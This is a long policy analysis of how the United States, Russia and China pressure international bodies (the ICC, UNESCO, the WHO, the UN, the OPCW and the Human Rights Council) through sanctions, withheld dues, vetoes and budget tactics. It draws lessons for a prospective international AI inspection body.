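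"Beyond dispute" is wrong as a statement of law. Article 27 of the Rome Statute expressly denies heads of state and government any immunity before the Court. Members accepted that rule when they joined, so the question is unsettled only for leaders of states that never did. But a bad legal argument from three governments is not retaliation, and the declaration itself imposes no penalty on the Court. It matters because two of the signatories had already acted against the Court, the United States with sanctions and Russia with criminal charges. The declaration also shows the limits of the signatories' power, since suspending a case through the Security Council takes nine votes, and either Britain or France, both members of the Court, could veto it.

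The combination of signatories is worrying for an AI body, because the two countries whose companies it would most need to inspect have agreed that an international court must not judge their leaders, even though they compete on almost everything else.

### The members meet in The Hague

The Assembly of States Parties usually holds its election-year sessions at UN headquarters in New York, where many members keep permanent missions. On 28 September its Bureau, the committee that runs the Assembly between sessions, moved the 2026 session to The Hague (ICC 2026). The United States had not yet sanctioned the Court itself, but it had already sanctioned some of the Court's elected officials, and its visa rules would have kept out some delegations and campaign groups. The Bureau said the move set no precedent.

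Because of the move to the Netherlands, the organisers cut the session from eleven days to eight and ran it through the weekend, according to *Governing Under Siege* (Jimenez Martinez, 2026). Small states with a mission in New York but none in the Netherlands had to send people or go unrepresented. The move also allowed President Akane, whom the United States had sanctioned in August, to speak to the Assembly in person on 30 November.

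The members also elected successors to six judges whose terms end in March 2027. Five of those six, including Akane, are under American sanctions. After they leave, only four of the nine sanctioned judges will have time left in their terms. The new judges, who stood for election knowing that sitting judges had been sanctioned, take office about four weeks before Licence 13 lapses.

Members had responded cautiously to the designation at first. The Bureau said that it "regrets" the measure, a word Jimenez Martinez found far too weak. The Assembly went somewhat further, though it did not name the United States. Kyodo reported that an Assembly resolution expressed deep concern about attempts to retaliate against the Court's staff for doing their work, and condemned the campaign to persuade members to leave, which has already succeeded with some countries.

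On 7 December, after a week of negotiation, all 125 members approved a separate resolution on how to deal with the United States. It did not adopt the American demands, but it created a contact group of up to eleven states, including the Netherlands as host, to talk to non-member states. Van den Berg quotes the group's "immediate priority" as "lifting measures which are threatening the functioning of the court". The members are to choose one or two states from each region by 21 December. The group can start work once the Assembly's president, the Finnish diplomat Päivi Kaukoranta, has approved those states. Kyodo expects Japan to join.

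### Rescue or ransom?

The members argue that they need the group because someone has to speak to Washington before April, and judges can't negotiate over their own cases and still act as judges. If governments negotiate, the Court can continue its trials. The members commit in the resolution to leaving the Statute unchanged, and their unanimous vote makes it harder for the United States to deal with them one at a time. Even a modest result, such as an extension of Licence 13, would be worth having, they argue.

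Critics see the member states as negotiating under threat. Anderson (2026), in *US sanctions against the ICC*, called the licence period a six-month ultimatum. Gaynor (2026), in *States parties to the ICC*, pointed out that dialogue takes two sides, and her headline described the members as "talking about dialogue with a gun to the head". The Coalition for the International Criminal Court published an *Open Letter to States Parties to the Rome Statute* (2026) on protecting the Court's jurisdiction and independence. The Hague Insider's *After the ICC Assembly* (2026) credited governments with uniting but raised serious questions about their strategy.

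Both descriptions fit the evidence so far. The members have conceded nothing on jurisdiction. But the State Department asked for diplomatic progress in October, and within nine weeks the members had set up a group to pursue it, so the threat has already changed what they do, if not what the Court does. It is harder to see what the group can offer, because the United States pays the Court no dues, wants no seat on its bench, and seeks only a limit on whom the Court may try.

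OFAC can extend its deadlines. In April 2018 it sanctioned Rusal, a Russian aluminium company controlled by the billionaire Oleg Deripaska, but let customers maintain or wind down existing contracts for a limited time. As the deadline approached, OFAC granted the first of several extensions, partly because a sudden cutoff would have disrupted the world's aluminium supply. It took Rusal off the list in January 2019, after Deripaska had given up control of the company. The contact group may well win extra months in the same way. To get the Court off the list, the Court's members would probably have to give up some of its power to prosecute.

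## What happened to UNESCO, the WHO and the UN when their largest payer stopped paying?

The United States pays no dues to the International Criminal Court, so it had to put pressure on the Court through banks and suppliers. It can hurt UNESCO, the WHO and the UN more simply, by withholding its dues, which have been 22% of assessed contributions at each, the largest share of any member. It stopped paying UNESCO in 2011 and the other two in 2025.

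### UNESCO and the automatic ban

The UNESCO cut-off followed from two much older laws. In 1990 Congress prohibited American funding for any UN body that admits the Palestine Liberation Organization as a member. In 1994 it extended the ban to any UN body that grants full membership as a state to a group without the internationally recognised attributes of statehood. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO)* identifies them as section 414 of Public Law 101-246 and section 410 of Public Law 103-236. Neither law let the president waive the ban.

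UNESCO's members admitted Palestine on 31 October 2011 by 107 votes to 14, with 52 abstentions. PBS reported that the Obama administration cut off American contributions later the same day. Obama had opposed the admission, but he had not wanted the cut-off either. According to Global Policy Forum, few people had noticed the two laws that required it, and the suspension surprised his own administration. He asked Congress for the power to waive the laws, and Congress did not grant it. An automatic ban makes a threat more credible because no president can back down from it, but it also prevents the president from bargaining once the threat has failed.

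The cut came while UNESCO was still waiting for the American payment. It left the agency $35 million short for the last two months of 2011, according to Swissinfo's *Unesco faces cost of Palestine vote*. UNESCO's working capital fund, the reserve that covers gaps between payments, held only $31 million, and the agency used all of it at once.

UNESCO had planned on $653 million for 2012 and 2013 combined but then expected only $465 million, according to an announcement carried by Globalnyt (2012). This 29% drop was larger than the American share of 22%. Israel had also stopped paying, but its share was tiny, so most of the difference probably came from the deficit left over from 2011. Irina Bokova, the director-general, told every department to plan for 29% less and called this realistic "in the face of the accumulated deficit", according to Israel National News.

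Bokova froze all programmes and hiring, cancelled planned work and offered staff voluntary retirement. She also cut spending on travel, translation and consultants. "I can't think of a single program that was not affected," she said. The natural sciences department lost 31% of its work-plan budget. It delayed filling more than 20 posts and spent the unused salaries on activities, which would otherwise have had no money. UNESCO's staff association complained that her account of the savings listed them "haphazardly".

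The United States remained a member of UNESCO for another seven years, so it still owed dues, and UNESCO kept counting them in its budget. In 2017 the Congressional Research Service put that budget at about $333 million a year, slightly more than the pre-crisis plan for 2012–13. More than a fifth of it was American dues, which the United States had not paid since 2011. UNESCO therefore had to work from a second, smaller spending plan based on the cash it expected to receive.

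In October 2017, after almost four years without a vote at UNESCO, the United States announced that it would leave at the end of 2018. The Trump administration's stated reasons were the need for reform, "continuing anti-Israel bias" and mounting arrears. The arrears, by then more than $550 million, had built up because American law forbade the government to pay them. That made them a strange complaint against UNESCO, although leaving did stop the debt from growing.

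Congress allowed a waiver for UNESCO in December 2022, and the United States rejoined in July 2023. It still owed $612 million from its previous membership, on top of new dues of more than $75 million a year. Secretary of State Antony Blinken, who was worried about Chinese influence, had argued that UNESCO was working on standards for artificial intelligence and that the United States should take part. The Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee shared that worry but opposed paying. In the committee's *Letter to Sec. Blinken Regarding Decision to Rejoin UNESCO* (2023), he called the payment an affront to the American tradition of supporting human rights, because in his view China was using UNESCO to legitimise its rule over ethnic minorities.

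In July 2025, after the United States had briefly returned to UNESCO, the second Trump administration announced that the country would leave again at the end of December 2026, according to UN News' *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency* (2025). It will be the third American exit, after those of 1984 and 2018. Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's director-general, regretted the decision but had expected it. She said UNESCO was "better protected in terms of budget" than other UN agencies, according to The Brussels Times' *UNESCO had expected US withdrawal, but still regrets it*.

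UNESCO will lose $75 million a year in American dues, nearly as much as in 2011, when the gap was about $80 million a year. The American share of UNESCO's money is often given as 22% in 2011 and 8% now, but the first figure is a share of members' dues and the second is a share of everything UNESCO receives, including voluntary contributions. Brookings' *What the US loses by exiting UNESCO* uses the 8% figure, as Azoulay did. The $75 million is 8% of an overall budget of about $940 million, but it is still more than a fifth of the regular budget. UNESCO is better prepared than it was in 2011 because it raises more voluntary money and has had 17 months to plan.

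### The WHO's year of notice

The United States first broke with the WHO in April 2020, when President Trump halted funding and accused the agency of mishandling COVID-19 and deferring to China. In July he gave a year's notice of withdrawal. Joe Biden cancelled the notice on 20 January 2021, his first day in office, so the exit never took effect.

Trump restarted the US withdrawal from the WHO on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, by signing Executive Order 14155. The United States left on 22 January 2026 after a year's notice, according to the US health department's *Fact Sheet* (2026). In principle, a year's notice gives an organisation time to adjust while the departing member keeps paying, but the WHO had almost no warning that it would lose the money. The United States stopped its funding and withdrew all its personnel during that year, as CDC's *United States Completes WHO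 Withdrawal* (2026) records.

This led to a dispute over unpaid dues. The WHO's constitution has no clause on leaving, but when the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave on a year's notice, provided the country met its financial obligations in full for the WHO's current fiscal year. By the WHO's count, the United States owed about $260 million for 2024 and 2025 when it left. American officials replied that nothing obliged the country to pay before its exit took effect.

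The WHO has the better case on the debt, since Congress wrote the promise to pay into the terms of membership. It is much less clear that breaking that promise keeps a country in the organisation against its will. The WHO referred the matter to its Executive Board and to the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of its members. The *Joint Statement by Secretary of State Rubio and Secretary of Health* (Rubio and Kennedy, 2026) complained that the WHO had not accepted the withdrawal and was claiming compensation. No court can collect the money, so the dispute is mostly about what the United States would have to settle if it ever wanted to return.

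In 2026 the United States made broadly the same complaints about the pandemic, reform and political independence as it had in the order a year earlier. In that order, Trump also said that China contributed nearly 90% less despite having far more people. That figure includes voluntary contributions. Dues are set by the UN's formula, and China's share of them at the WHO rose to 20% for 2026–27.

The WHO (2026) replied that the withdrawal "makes both the United States and the world less safe". It denied that it had failed during the pandemic, saying that fewer than 100 cases and no deaths had been reported outside China when it declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020. It also said it had never recommended lockdowns or vaccine mandates, which were decisions for governments. However, an independent panel set up at the members' request concluded in 2021 that the WHO could have declared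 the emergency about a week earlier. That criticism is fair, but a week's delay is a weak reason to leave the agency five years later.

In May 2025 the WHO's members approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026–27, 21% below the $5.3 billion originally proposed. That November the WHO told them it expected to lose 2,371 of its 9,401 posts, about a quarter, between January 2025 and June 2026. The American exit was only part of the cause, because several European governments were cutting their foreign aid at the same time.

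The Assembly also raised dues by 20%, as it had two years before. A country that paid $10 million under the 2022–23 budget now owes $14.4 million, if its share is unchanged. The second rise replaces most of the American dues. Without the United States, the WHO could collect only 78% of its former dues, and the rise brings this up to almost 94%.

But most of what the United States gave the WHO was voluntary rather than dues: roughly $1 billion of about $1.28 billion in 2022 and 2023, by the WHO's figures. The latest rise in dues brings in only about $180 million from the other members over two years. The WHO can therefore keep much of its core staff, but programmes that relied on American grants have to find another donor or shrink.

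### How two late payers empty the UN's account

The UN's problem is different because neither of its largest payers has left. The UN bills its members at the start of the year and gives them 30 days to pay. In 2026 only 55 of the 193 paid on time, according to the United Nations' *Member States Must Pay Assessed Contributions in Full, on Time* (2026). JURIST's *HRW report says UN funding crisis from unpaid dues puts human rights* (2026) reports that 120 had paid in full by 13 July.

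A handful of countries owe most of the unpaid money. If the United States and China pay nothing until late in the year and every other member pays promptly, the UN has 58% of its income to spend in the meantime. If it spends evenly, that money lasts just under seven months and runs out by the end of July. This is close to what happened in 2026. In May, Catherine Pollard, the UN's head of management, warned that the regular budget's cash would last only until the middle of August. An AI body that copied the UN's scale of dues would run out of money at the same point in the year if the same two countries paid late.

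The United States had long paid its UN contributions late because its government's financial year begins on 1 October, so it usually pays the January bill in the autumn. UN managers could plan for this delay but not for 2025, when the United States stopped paying altogether, according to Human Rights Watch's *The UN Funding Crisis and Human Rights Work* (2026). In July of that year Congress also cancelled money it had already approved for some UN accounts, as Legis1 reported.

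The Trump administration said it wanted the UN to return to its core work of keeping the peace. It also wanted lower staff pay and fewer peacekeeping missions. The Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* (2026) says that in April 2026 the administration reportedly told other members it would pay a "significant" part of its debt if the Secretary-General changed the pension system and abolished more senior posts. In the United Nations' *Statement attributable to the Spokesperson for the Secretary-General* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres's spokesperson had already called dues a legal obligation under the Charter for all members, "including the United States". Guterres is right on the law, because the Charter does not let one member attach conditions to its share of a budget the Assembly has approved.

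Saving money is unlikely to be the main motive for withholding payment. The US share of the UN's $3.45 billion regular budget is 22%, or about $760 million, which equals 1.5% of the State Department's $50.7 billion budget. The payment matters far more to the UN than to Washington, which makes it useful for bargaining.

China normally pays in full, but months late. JURIST attributes the delay largely to a desire for control over UN affairs. The evidence for this is weak, because slow paperwork would cause the same delays. The motive makes no difference to the UN's cash flow, though. At the end of April 2026, China owed $429 million to the regular budget and the United States owed $2.04 billion. Japan owed $152 million, so ordinary lateness is not limited to the two rivals.

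### Returning money that never arrived

An old accounting rule made these shortages worse. After each budget period, the UN had to credit any unspent money against its members' future dues. The rule reasonably kept the UN from hoarding money when it spent less than planned, but it also applied when the UN cancelled a programme because a member had not paid. The cost of that programme still counted as a saving, and the UN had to credit it to the members.

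Suppose a body needs $100 million a year and its members always pay 90% of what it bills.

- In the first round, the body bills $100 million and collects $90 million. It leaves $10 million of its programme undone and owes the members a $10 million credit.
- In the second round, the credit reduces the bill to $90 million, and the members pay $81 million. The programme still costs $100 million, so the next credit is $19 million.
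- In the third round, the body bills $81 million and collects about $73 million.

By then its income covers less than three-quarters of the programme, although members have always paid at least 90% of each bill. Members in arrears also received the credits, even if they had paid nothing.

By 2026 the sums were large enough to threaten the whole UN. Under the old rule, it would have had to credit members $420 million in January 2027, about 13% of its regular budget, and another $900 million in peacekeeping funds that July. Chandramouli Ramanathan, the UN's controller, gave these figures in Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026).

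The General Assembly changed the rule on 30 June 2026. For a four-year trial period, the UN will return unspent money only when it has the cash, according to Global Issues' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026). The change stops an old shortage from producing a new one, but the UN still runs short in the current year when a member does not pay. Ramanathan thought the change would prevent a crash but "not do away with all the problems", and he said at the time that the UN had no cash for September.

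### The UN's position in late 2026

The New Indian Express' *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (2026) reported that the United States paid $725 million to the UN's regular budget and $102 million for peacekeeping that September. The first payment reduced the American debt to the regular budget to $1.31 billion at the end of the month. In October, India's delegate told the Assembly's budget committee that members owed a total of $1.46 billion, down from $1.87 billion a year earlier, and that one country owed more than 90% of it. If so, the other 192 members together owed less than $150 million, which means China had paid most of its bill by then.

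American arrears for peacekeeping, by contrast, rose from $2.25 billion at the end of April to $2.95 billion at the end of September, because new bills exceeded payments. The UN had already begun cutting peacekeeping spending by 15%.

The combined American debt of $4.26 billion is close to the level at which the United States would lose its vote in the General Assembly. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member loses its vote once its arrears equal its dues for the previous two years. For the United States, two years of regular and peacekeeping dues come to roughly $4.4 billion. The UN leaves the current year's bills out of this calculation, so the debt that counts is smaller than the total, but another year of small payments could put the vote at risk. Even without that vote, the United States would keep its seat and its veto in the Security Council.

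The UN has cut its budget and posts to survive. The Assembly approved a regular budget for 2026 about 7% below 2025's, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly approves $3.45 billion UN regular budget for 2026* (2025). The Congressional Research Service gives the cut as 15%, roughly what Guterres had proposed before the Assembly restored some $200 million. By October 2026 the Secretariat had cut 3,116 posts. Guterres said that early planning and voluntary departures had softened the effect on staff, according to Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026). He proposed making a further small cut for 2027, abolishing some senior posts and downgrading 14 others. These proposals overlap with what Washington had asked for in April, but the UN's own reform programme, which began in 2025, was already looking for such savings.

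### Why the same share did different damage

The United States owed 22% of the dues at all three bodies, so the size of its share can't explain why some coped better than others.

| Case | What the body lost | Warning before the money stopped | Recovery so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO, 2011 | 22% of dues | None | The United States rejoined in 2023 |
| UNESCO, 2026 | More than a fifth of dues, or 8% of overall budget | 17 months from announcement to exit | The exit has yet to take effect |
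| WHO, 2025 | 22% of dues and roughly $1 billion in voluntary money per two years | A year's formal notice, but almost none in practice | Other members pay 20% more; the budget and staff are smaller |
| UN regular budget, 2025–26 | 22% of dues unpaid, and a further 20% late | None | The United States paid $725 million and still owes $1.31 billion |

How the bodies made cuts depended heavily on how much warning they had. UNESCO had to freeze everything in 2011, including work it would have preferred to keep. The UN began planning its latest round of job losses a year and a half ahead and could rely partly on staff who volunteered to leave. But the WHO found that formal notice helps little unless the departing member keeps paying during the notice period.

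When a state stops paying, it can be better for the budget if the state also gives up its membership, because the remaining members can then divide its share among themselves. UNESCO did this after the United States left in 2018, and China's share of its dues rose to about 15.5%, compared with 12% at the UN. If a state stays without paying, the others have no duty to cover its share. At the UN, the United States also kept its place on the committee that negotiates the budget it was not paying for. Dividing up a departed member's share does make the body depend more on its next-largest payer, which for an AI body would probably be China.

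Recovery has depended mostly on American elections. Biden reversed the first WHO withdrawal within months, and the United States returned to UNESCO under George W. Bush in 2003 and again under Biden. Neither agency could do much to speed this up. UNESCO's $31 million reserve would have covered less than five months of an $80 million annual gap, and the second time the United States did not return for almost twelve years. UNESCO could postpone much of its work in the meantime, but an AI body that cancelled its inspections for even one year could not make them up later, because the companies would by then have trained and released new models.

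## How do Russia and China press international bodies?

Russia and China press international bodies mostly through votes inside them. Both have a veto in the Security Council, diplomats on the committees that write the UN's budget, and a dozen or so governments that reliably vote with them. Neither can close a judge's bank account in The Hague, and neither has refused to pay the UN as the United States did in 2025, although China pays late. How much they can achieve through votes depends heavily on the voting rule, because one objection can stop some decisions while others need only a majority.

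### The panel that watched North Korea

The Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006, after the country's first nuclear test. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*, the Council added a panel of eight experts in 2009, appointed by the Secretary-General, to help its sanctions committee. The panel named ships and companies that helped North Korea evade the sanctions, but it could not punish anyone. Its mandate ran for about a year at a time, and the Council renewed it unanimously for 14 years.

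On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. Thirteen of the Security Council's 15 members voted for the renewal, and China abstained. The panel closed at the end of April.

The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee* summarises the debate. Russia's delegate argued that the sanctions no longer reflected reality, burdened ordinary North Koreans and had no end date. He accused the panel of relying on newspaper headlines and poor photographs, and said it had become "a weapon" for the West. China agreed that sanctions should not last for ever. The American delegate said Russia vetoed the extension because the panel had begun to report on Russia's own violations over the previous year. South Korea's delegate compared the veto to smashing a security camera to avoid getting caught.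 Several members said Russia was by then buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine.

The timing fits retaliation. After the vote, Russia's delegate complained of "unfounded insinuations against the Russian Federation", which came close to naming the reports as his reason. It is harder to judge whether Russia would have relented. It had offered to keep the panel if the sanctions expired after a year unless the Council renewed them, and that policy demand could have been sincere. But Russia had supported both the sanctions and the panel until the panel's reports began to cover Russia, so the American explanation is probably right.

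The Council's rules made this easy. The panel would expire unless the Council renewed it, so Russia only had to block the renewal. The sanctions had no end date, so lifting them would have required a new resolution, which the United States could veto. Any veto-holder could just as easily close an AI body whose mandate needed renewing every year.

In October 2024, the United States and ten of its partners, including Japan, South Korea, Britain and France, set up a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, according to 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025). The team's first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia, the subject Russia had least wanted the old panel to examine. Its second, that October, covered cyber theft and North Korean IT workers abroad. In January 2026, the State Department alleged that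 North Korea had stolen another $400 million in cryptocurrency since that report, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026).

Russia can't veto the new team, but the team lacks the standing of the old panel, whose Russian and Chinese experts made its findings hard to dismiss as Western propaganda. North Korea calls the new team "illegal" and irrelevant to the UN, according to Daily Maverick's *North Korea condemns multilateral sanction monitoring activity, KCNA says*. The Council's own sanctions committee remains in place, but Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) suggests it still had no chair that summer.

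### Naming who used chemical weapons

Russia had used the same method against an earlier investigation. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks that its 193 members keep to the treaty banning chemical weapons. From 2015 it ran a joint investigation with the UN into who had carried out gas attacks in Syria, Russia's ally. The investigators blamed the Syrian government for several of the attacks, and in November 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate.

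Britain and its allies then took the question to the OPCW, where no country has a veto. At a special session of its members on 27 June 2018, they proposed that the organisation name culprits itself. The proposal needed two-thirds of the votes cast and got more than three-quarters, with 82 in favour, 24 against and 26 abstentions, according to SIPRI, a Swedish research institute.

Russia's UN ambassador had argued beforehand that only the Security Council could legitimately set up such an investigation, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*. Kalamanov (2018), in *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov, Head of the Delegation*, expressed Russia's "categorical disagreement" and complained of efforts to politicise and divide the organisation. The legal objection was arguable, since the treaty doesn't expressly mention naming culprits. But Russia was also asking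 to return the decision to the one body where it could veto an investigation. After the vote, Russia's envoy cast doubt on the organisation's future, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Envoy* (2018).

That November Russia tried again, this time with China. Al-Bab's *Syria chemical attacks* (2018) describes their proposal as an apparent attempt to obstruct the new investigation team. Members rejected it by 82 votes to 30 (The Moscow Times, 2018). Russia and its allies also forced the first ever vote on the organisation's budget, which members normally pass by consensus. The budget passed by 99 votes to 27, so the team got its money. In April 2020 the team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks on the town of Ltamenah.

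Russia and its allies had more success where the rules required consensus. A review conference later that November ended without an agreed final document because members disagreed over how to describe the Syrian attacks. Britain blamed "a very small minority", while Russia accused the West of breaking consensus, according to the Arms Control Association's *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference* (2018).

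Russia had also tried to spy on the organisation. On 13 April 2018 Dutch military intelligence caught four Russian officers in The Hague with a hired car parked beside the OPCW's headquarters. They had equipment in the boot for breaking into the organisation's wireless network. The Dutch expelled them and made the case public that October. Moscow called the trip routine and accused Western governments of spy mania.

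The operation came two months before the vote on naming culprits, so it cannot have been punishment for that vote. At the time, the OPCW was handling two cases that mattered to Russia: the nerve agent used on a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, and a suspected gas attack on the Syrian town of Douma. With access to the OPCW's network, Russia might have seen the evidence before the OPCW published it, and perhaps the witnesses' names. An AI body would be an even more tempting target because its files could include AI companies' trade secrets.

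### The Xinjiang assessment

China's best-known campaign was against a UN assessment of its treatment of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim minorities in the Xinjiang region. In December 2021 the UN human rights office said it would publish the assessment within weeks, but it did not appear for months. The following summer, Chinese diplomats circulated a letter among governments' missions in Geneva urging Michelle Bachelet, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, not to publish it. In August she confirmed that about 40 governments had signed such a letter, and said she was under great pressure from both sides.

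Bachelet published the assessment on 31 August 2022, minutes before her term ended. It concluded that China may have committed crimes against humanity. China issued a long rebuttal alongside it, arguing that its measures were lawful counter-terrorism and that the assessment relied on disinformation from anti-China groups. Its ambassador in Geneva, Chen Xu, then said that the office had closed the door to cooperation. The lobbying may have delayed publication by several months, but it didn't prevent the finding.

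China did better at stopping the Human Rights Council, an elected group of 47 states, from debating the assessment. *Call for debate on rights violations in Xinjiang rejected* (Radio Free Asia, 2022) reports that the United States and Norway requested the debate. Their draft motion did not condemn China or order an investigation. On 6 October 2022 the Council rejected it by 19 votes to 17, with 11 abstentions. The New Arab reported that this was only the second motion to fail in the Council's 16 years. Ukraine abstained and later said it supported the debate, but Human Rights Watch (2022) noted that Ukraine's vote would only have narrowed the margin to 19–18.

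Chen told the other members that "today China is targeted. Tomorrow any other developing country could be targeted", according to Axios' *UN Human Rights Council rejects debate on Xinjiang abuses* (2022). Indonesia, Pakistan and Qatar, which all have Muslim majorities, voted with China, according to FIDH's *UN Human Rights Council voted against debate on human rights violations* (2022). OpenGlobalRights' *The Human Rights Council’s failure to protect Uyghurs in China* describes the result as an example of China turning economic power into political influence. That influence probably explains some of the votes. But many governments dislike any scrutiny of individual countries, partly because they may be next, and the vote count doesn't show which governments feared China and which agreed with it.

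Refusing to hold a debate takes nothing away from the human rights office, so calling the vote retaliation would be an exaggeration. China's break in cooperation with the office is closer to retaliation, because Chen tied it directly to the assessment.

China has kept to the same argument since. In March 2026 its delegate Li Xiaomei told the Council that all 13 of the Council's country-specific mechanisms targeted developing countries and that they cost tens of millions of dollars, according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster. The claim about targeting is doubtful, since the Council also has an expert on Russia, which the UN does not class as a developing country. The claim about cost is fair, though tens of millions would be less than 3% of the UN's $3.45 billion regular budget.

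### How a losing proposal can still cut a budget

The General Assembly's Fifth Committee decides how many investigators the UN human rights office can hire. *Budget Battles at the UN* (Datt, 2025) draws on interviews with 37 diplomats, officials and experts and on six years of the committee's confidential negotiating drafts. The International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), a campaign group based in Geneva, published the study.

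A request for money goes first to an advisory committee of 21 people, who are supposed to act as independent experts, and then to the Fifth Committee. The advisory committee's recommendation takes effect unless the Fifth Committee explicitly decides otherwise, and on most of the budget the Fifth Committee tries to act by consensus. Suppose the human rights office asks for 100 new posts and the advisory committee recommends 60. European states propose restoring all 100, and Russia proposes none. The two sides can't agree, so the office gets the recommended 60, which is 40 fewer than it requested, even though Russia's proposal failed.

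The office asked for 312 new posts in the budgets for 2021 to 2025, and the advisory committee opposed 124 of them. The committee also recommended cutting the human rights budget by between 1% and 4% each year, but the development budget by less than 0.6%. In those five years, the Fifth Committee overturned only two of the advisory committee's recommendations on the office's staff.

Russia and China made proposals that went much further. In the talks on the 2020 budget, Russia wanted to halve the office's budget for things other than posts. A year later it tried to abolish 16 long-term temporary positions. In 2021 the two countries jointly proposed removing all funding for 17 Human Rights Council resolutions, most of them on individual countries. None of these proposals passed, but Datt argues that they still served their purpose by making a compromise impossible. Russia usually acts openly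 and China more quietly, often through the G77, a large group of developing countries that negotiates much of the budget together.

This account is plausible, but part of it is hard to check. The interviews were anonymous, Russia declined to take part and China did not reply. The advisory committee meets in private, so outsiders can't tell which cuts come from Chinese or Russian pressure and which from ordinary cost-cutting. One UN official called the committee "an austerity committee". Doubts about its independence also extend beyond those two countries. In August 2025, six members, from Germany, India, South Korea, Japan, Britain and Ivory Coast, also appeared on the staff lists of their countries' UN missions.

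When Russia, China and their partners put proposals to an open vote, they lose heavily. Each December since 2022 they have asked the Fifth Committee to deny all funding to a list of Human Rights Council resolutions, mostly ones that authorize investigations of the sponsors. The figures for 2022 to 2024 come from Datt, and those for 2025 from the United Nations' *Administrative and Budgetary Committee*, a transcript of the meeting.

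| Year | Resolutions on the list | For cutting the money | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 13 | 15 | 80 | 57 |
| 2023 | 8 | 17 | 73 | 52 |
| 2024 | 9 | 15 | 79 | 52 |
| 2025 | 18 | 14 | 85 | 48 |

The list has grown, but support for it has not. The majority against it, though wide, is not very committed, since about a third of the states voting abstain every year, including some that had voted in Geneva for investigations on the list.

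In 2025, Russia gave the "politicization and lack of justification" of the resolutions as its reason. Denmark replied for the European Union that the Fifth Committee's job is to fund decisions that other UN bodies have made, without reopening them. China is the only sponsor whose record has never been the subject of a Human Rights Council resolution. It may be protecting its partners, or trying to weaken country investigations before it faces one itself.

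China also makes a procedural argument. In 2022 the Secretary-General's draft budget included money for some investigations before the Council had renewed them, and China (2022) objected that this broke the principle of "mandate first, programme next, budget last". The rule is reasonable, and other developing countries raised similar doubts. But China applies its concern about spending selectively. In 2023 it tried to get all 30 posts that the Secretary-General had requested for a resolution on economic and social rights, which China had helped to lead, although the advisory committee supported only 24.

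The United States and Israel have used the Fifth Committee in the same way, and their efforts also failed. Israel has tried seven times since 2009 to block money for work on the Palestinian territories, more often than any other country has tried to defund human rights work in the committee. The United States backed all five Israeli attempts between 2018 and 2024, according to ISHR's *Defunding human rights*. In 2020 the first Trump administration proposed cutting all $22.3 million that the human rights office spent on supporting the Council.

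The 2026 budget abolished 117 posts at the human rights office, about a sixth of the total. Secretary-General António Guterres had proposed cutting 105 under his savings programme, and the advisory committee added the rest. European and Latin American states tried to limit the cuts, but ISHR's *UN80 Reform* reports that extreme proposals from Russia and Belarus again led negotiators to settle on the advisory committee's figures. In a separate negotiation over new investigations, China made all the proposals to endorse or deepen the cuts, but exempted work on vaccines and economic rights.

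Nearly all the abolished posts were vacant because the UN had frozen hiring when it ran short of cash. It ran short mainly because the United States refused to pay what it owed. Russia and China had helped to steer the budget process that then abolished the posts. There is no sign that the three governments planned this together.

### Prison sentences for the Court's judges

Russia's most direct retaliation has been against the International Criminal Court (ICC). On 17 March 2023 the ICC issued warrants for President Putin and his children's commissioner, Maria Lvova-Belova, over the deportation of Ukrainian children. Russia opened a criminal case within days. On 12 December 2025 the Moscow City Court convicted the ICC's prosecutor, Karim Khan, and eight current and former ICC judges in their absence. Khan was sentenced to 15 years, and the judges to between three and a half and 15 years,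 according to The Moscow Times (2025).

The Russian prosecutor's office said that Khan had unlawfully opened proceedings against Russian citizens and that the judges had knowingly issued illegal warrants. One of the charges was "knowingly illegal detention", although the Court had detained neither of the two Russians. Another charge was preparing an attack on a representative of a foreign state to provoke war. Mediazona (2025), an independent Russian news site, says this charge effectively treats the prosecution of Putin as an act of war. Russia put the nine on an international wanted list. UN human rights experts called the convictions a "flagrant violation of international law", according to JURIST's *UN experts denounce Russia conviction of ICC prosecutor* (2026).

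Russia and the United States are both entitled to dispute the Court's jurisdiction, but sentencing judges to prison for disagreeing is retaliation, and so is freezing their bank accounts. Of the Russian and Chinese cases, this one most clearly passes the tests of timing and stated reason.

Four of the nine are also under American sanctions: Khan and the judges Ibáñez Carranza and Alapini-Gansou since 2025, and Akane since August 2026. The Insider's *Russia issues prison sentences in absentia against ICC judges* lists all the names. Russia can carry out the prison sentences only if those convicted enter Russia or a country willing to hand them over. The American sanctions, which can lead to a cancelled credit card, caused the losses that Khan and Ibáñez Carranza have described in their daily lives. Being on Russia's wanted list is still frightening, because the European Court of Human Rights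 held Russia responsible for the murder in London of Alexander Litvinenko, a critic of Russia.

Russia and China use different methods in large part because they have different leverage. Russia has little financial leverage over the UN or foreign banks. China could do serious damage by withholding its UN dues, but it is gaining influence inside the organisation and would lose some of it by withdrawing. Russia has still withheld payments and withdrawn from agreements when that suited it. In 2017 it stopped paying the Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organisation, after the Council's parliamentary assembly had suspended its delegates' votes over the seizure of Crimea. In November 2016 it withdrew its signature from the Rome Statute, two days after the International Criminal Court's prosecutor described its control of Crimea as an occupation.

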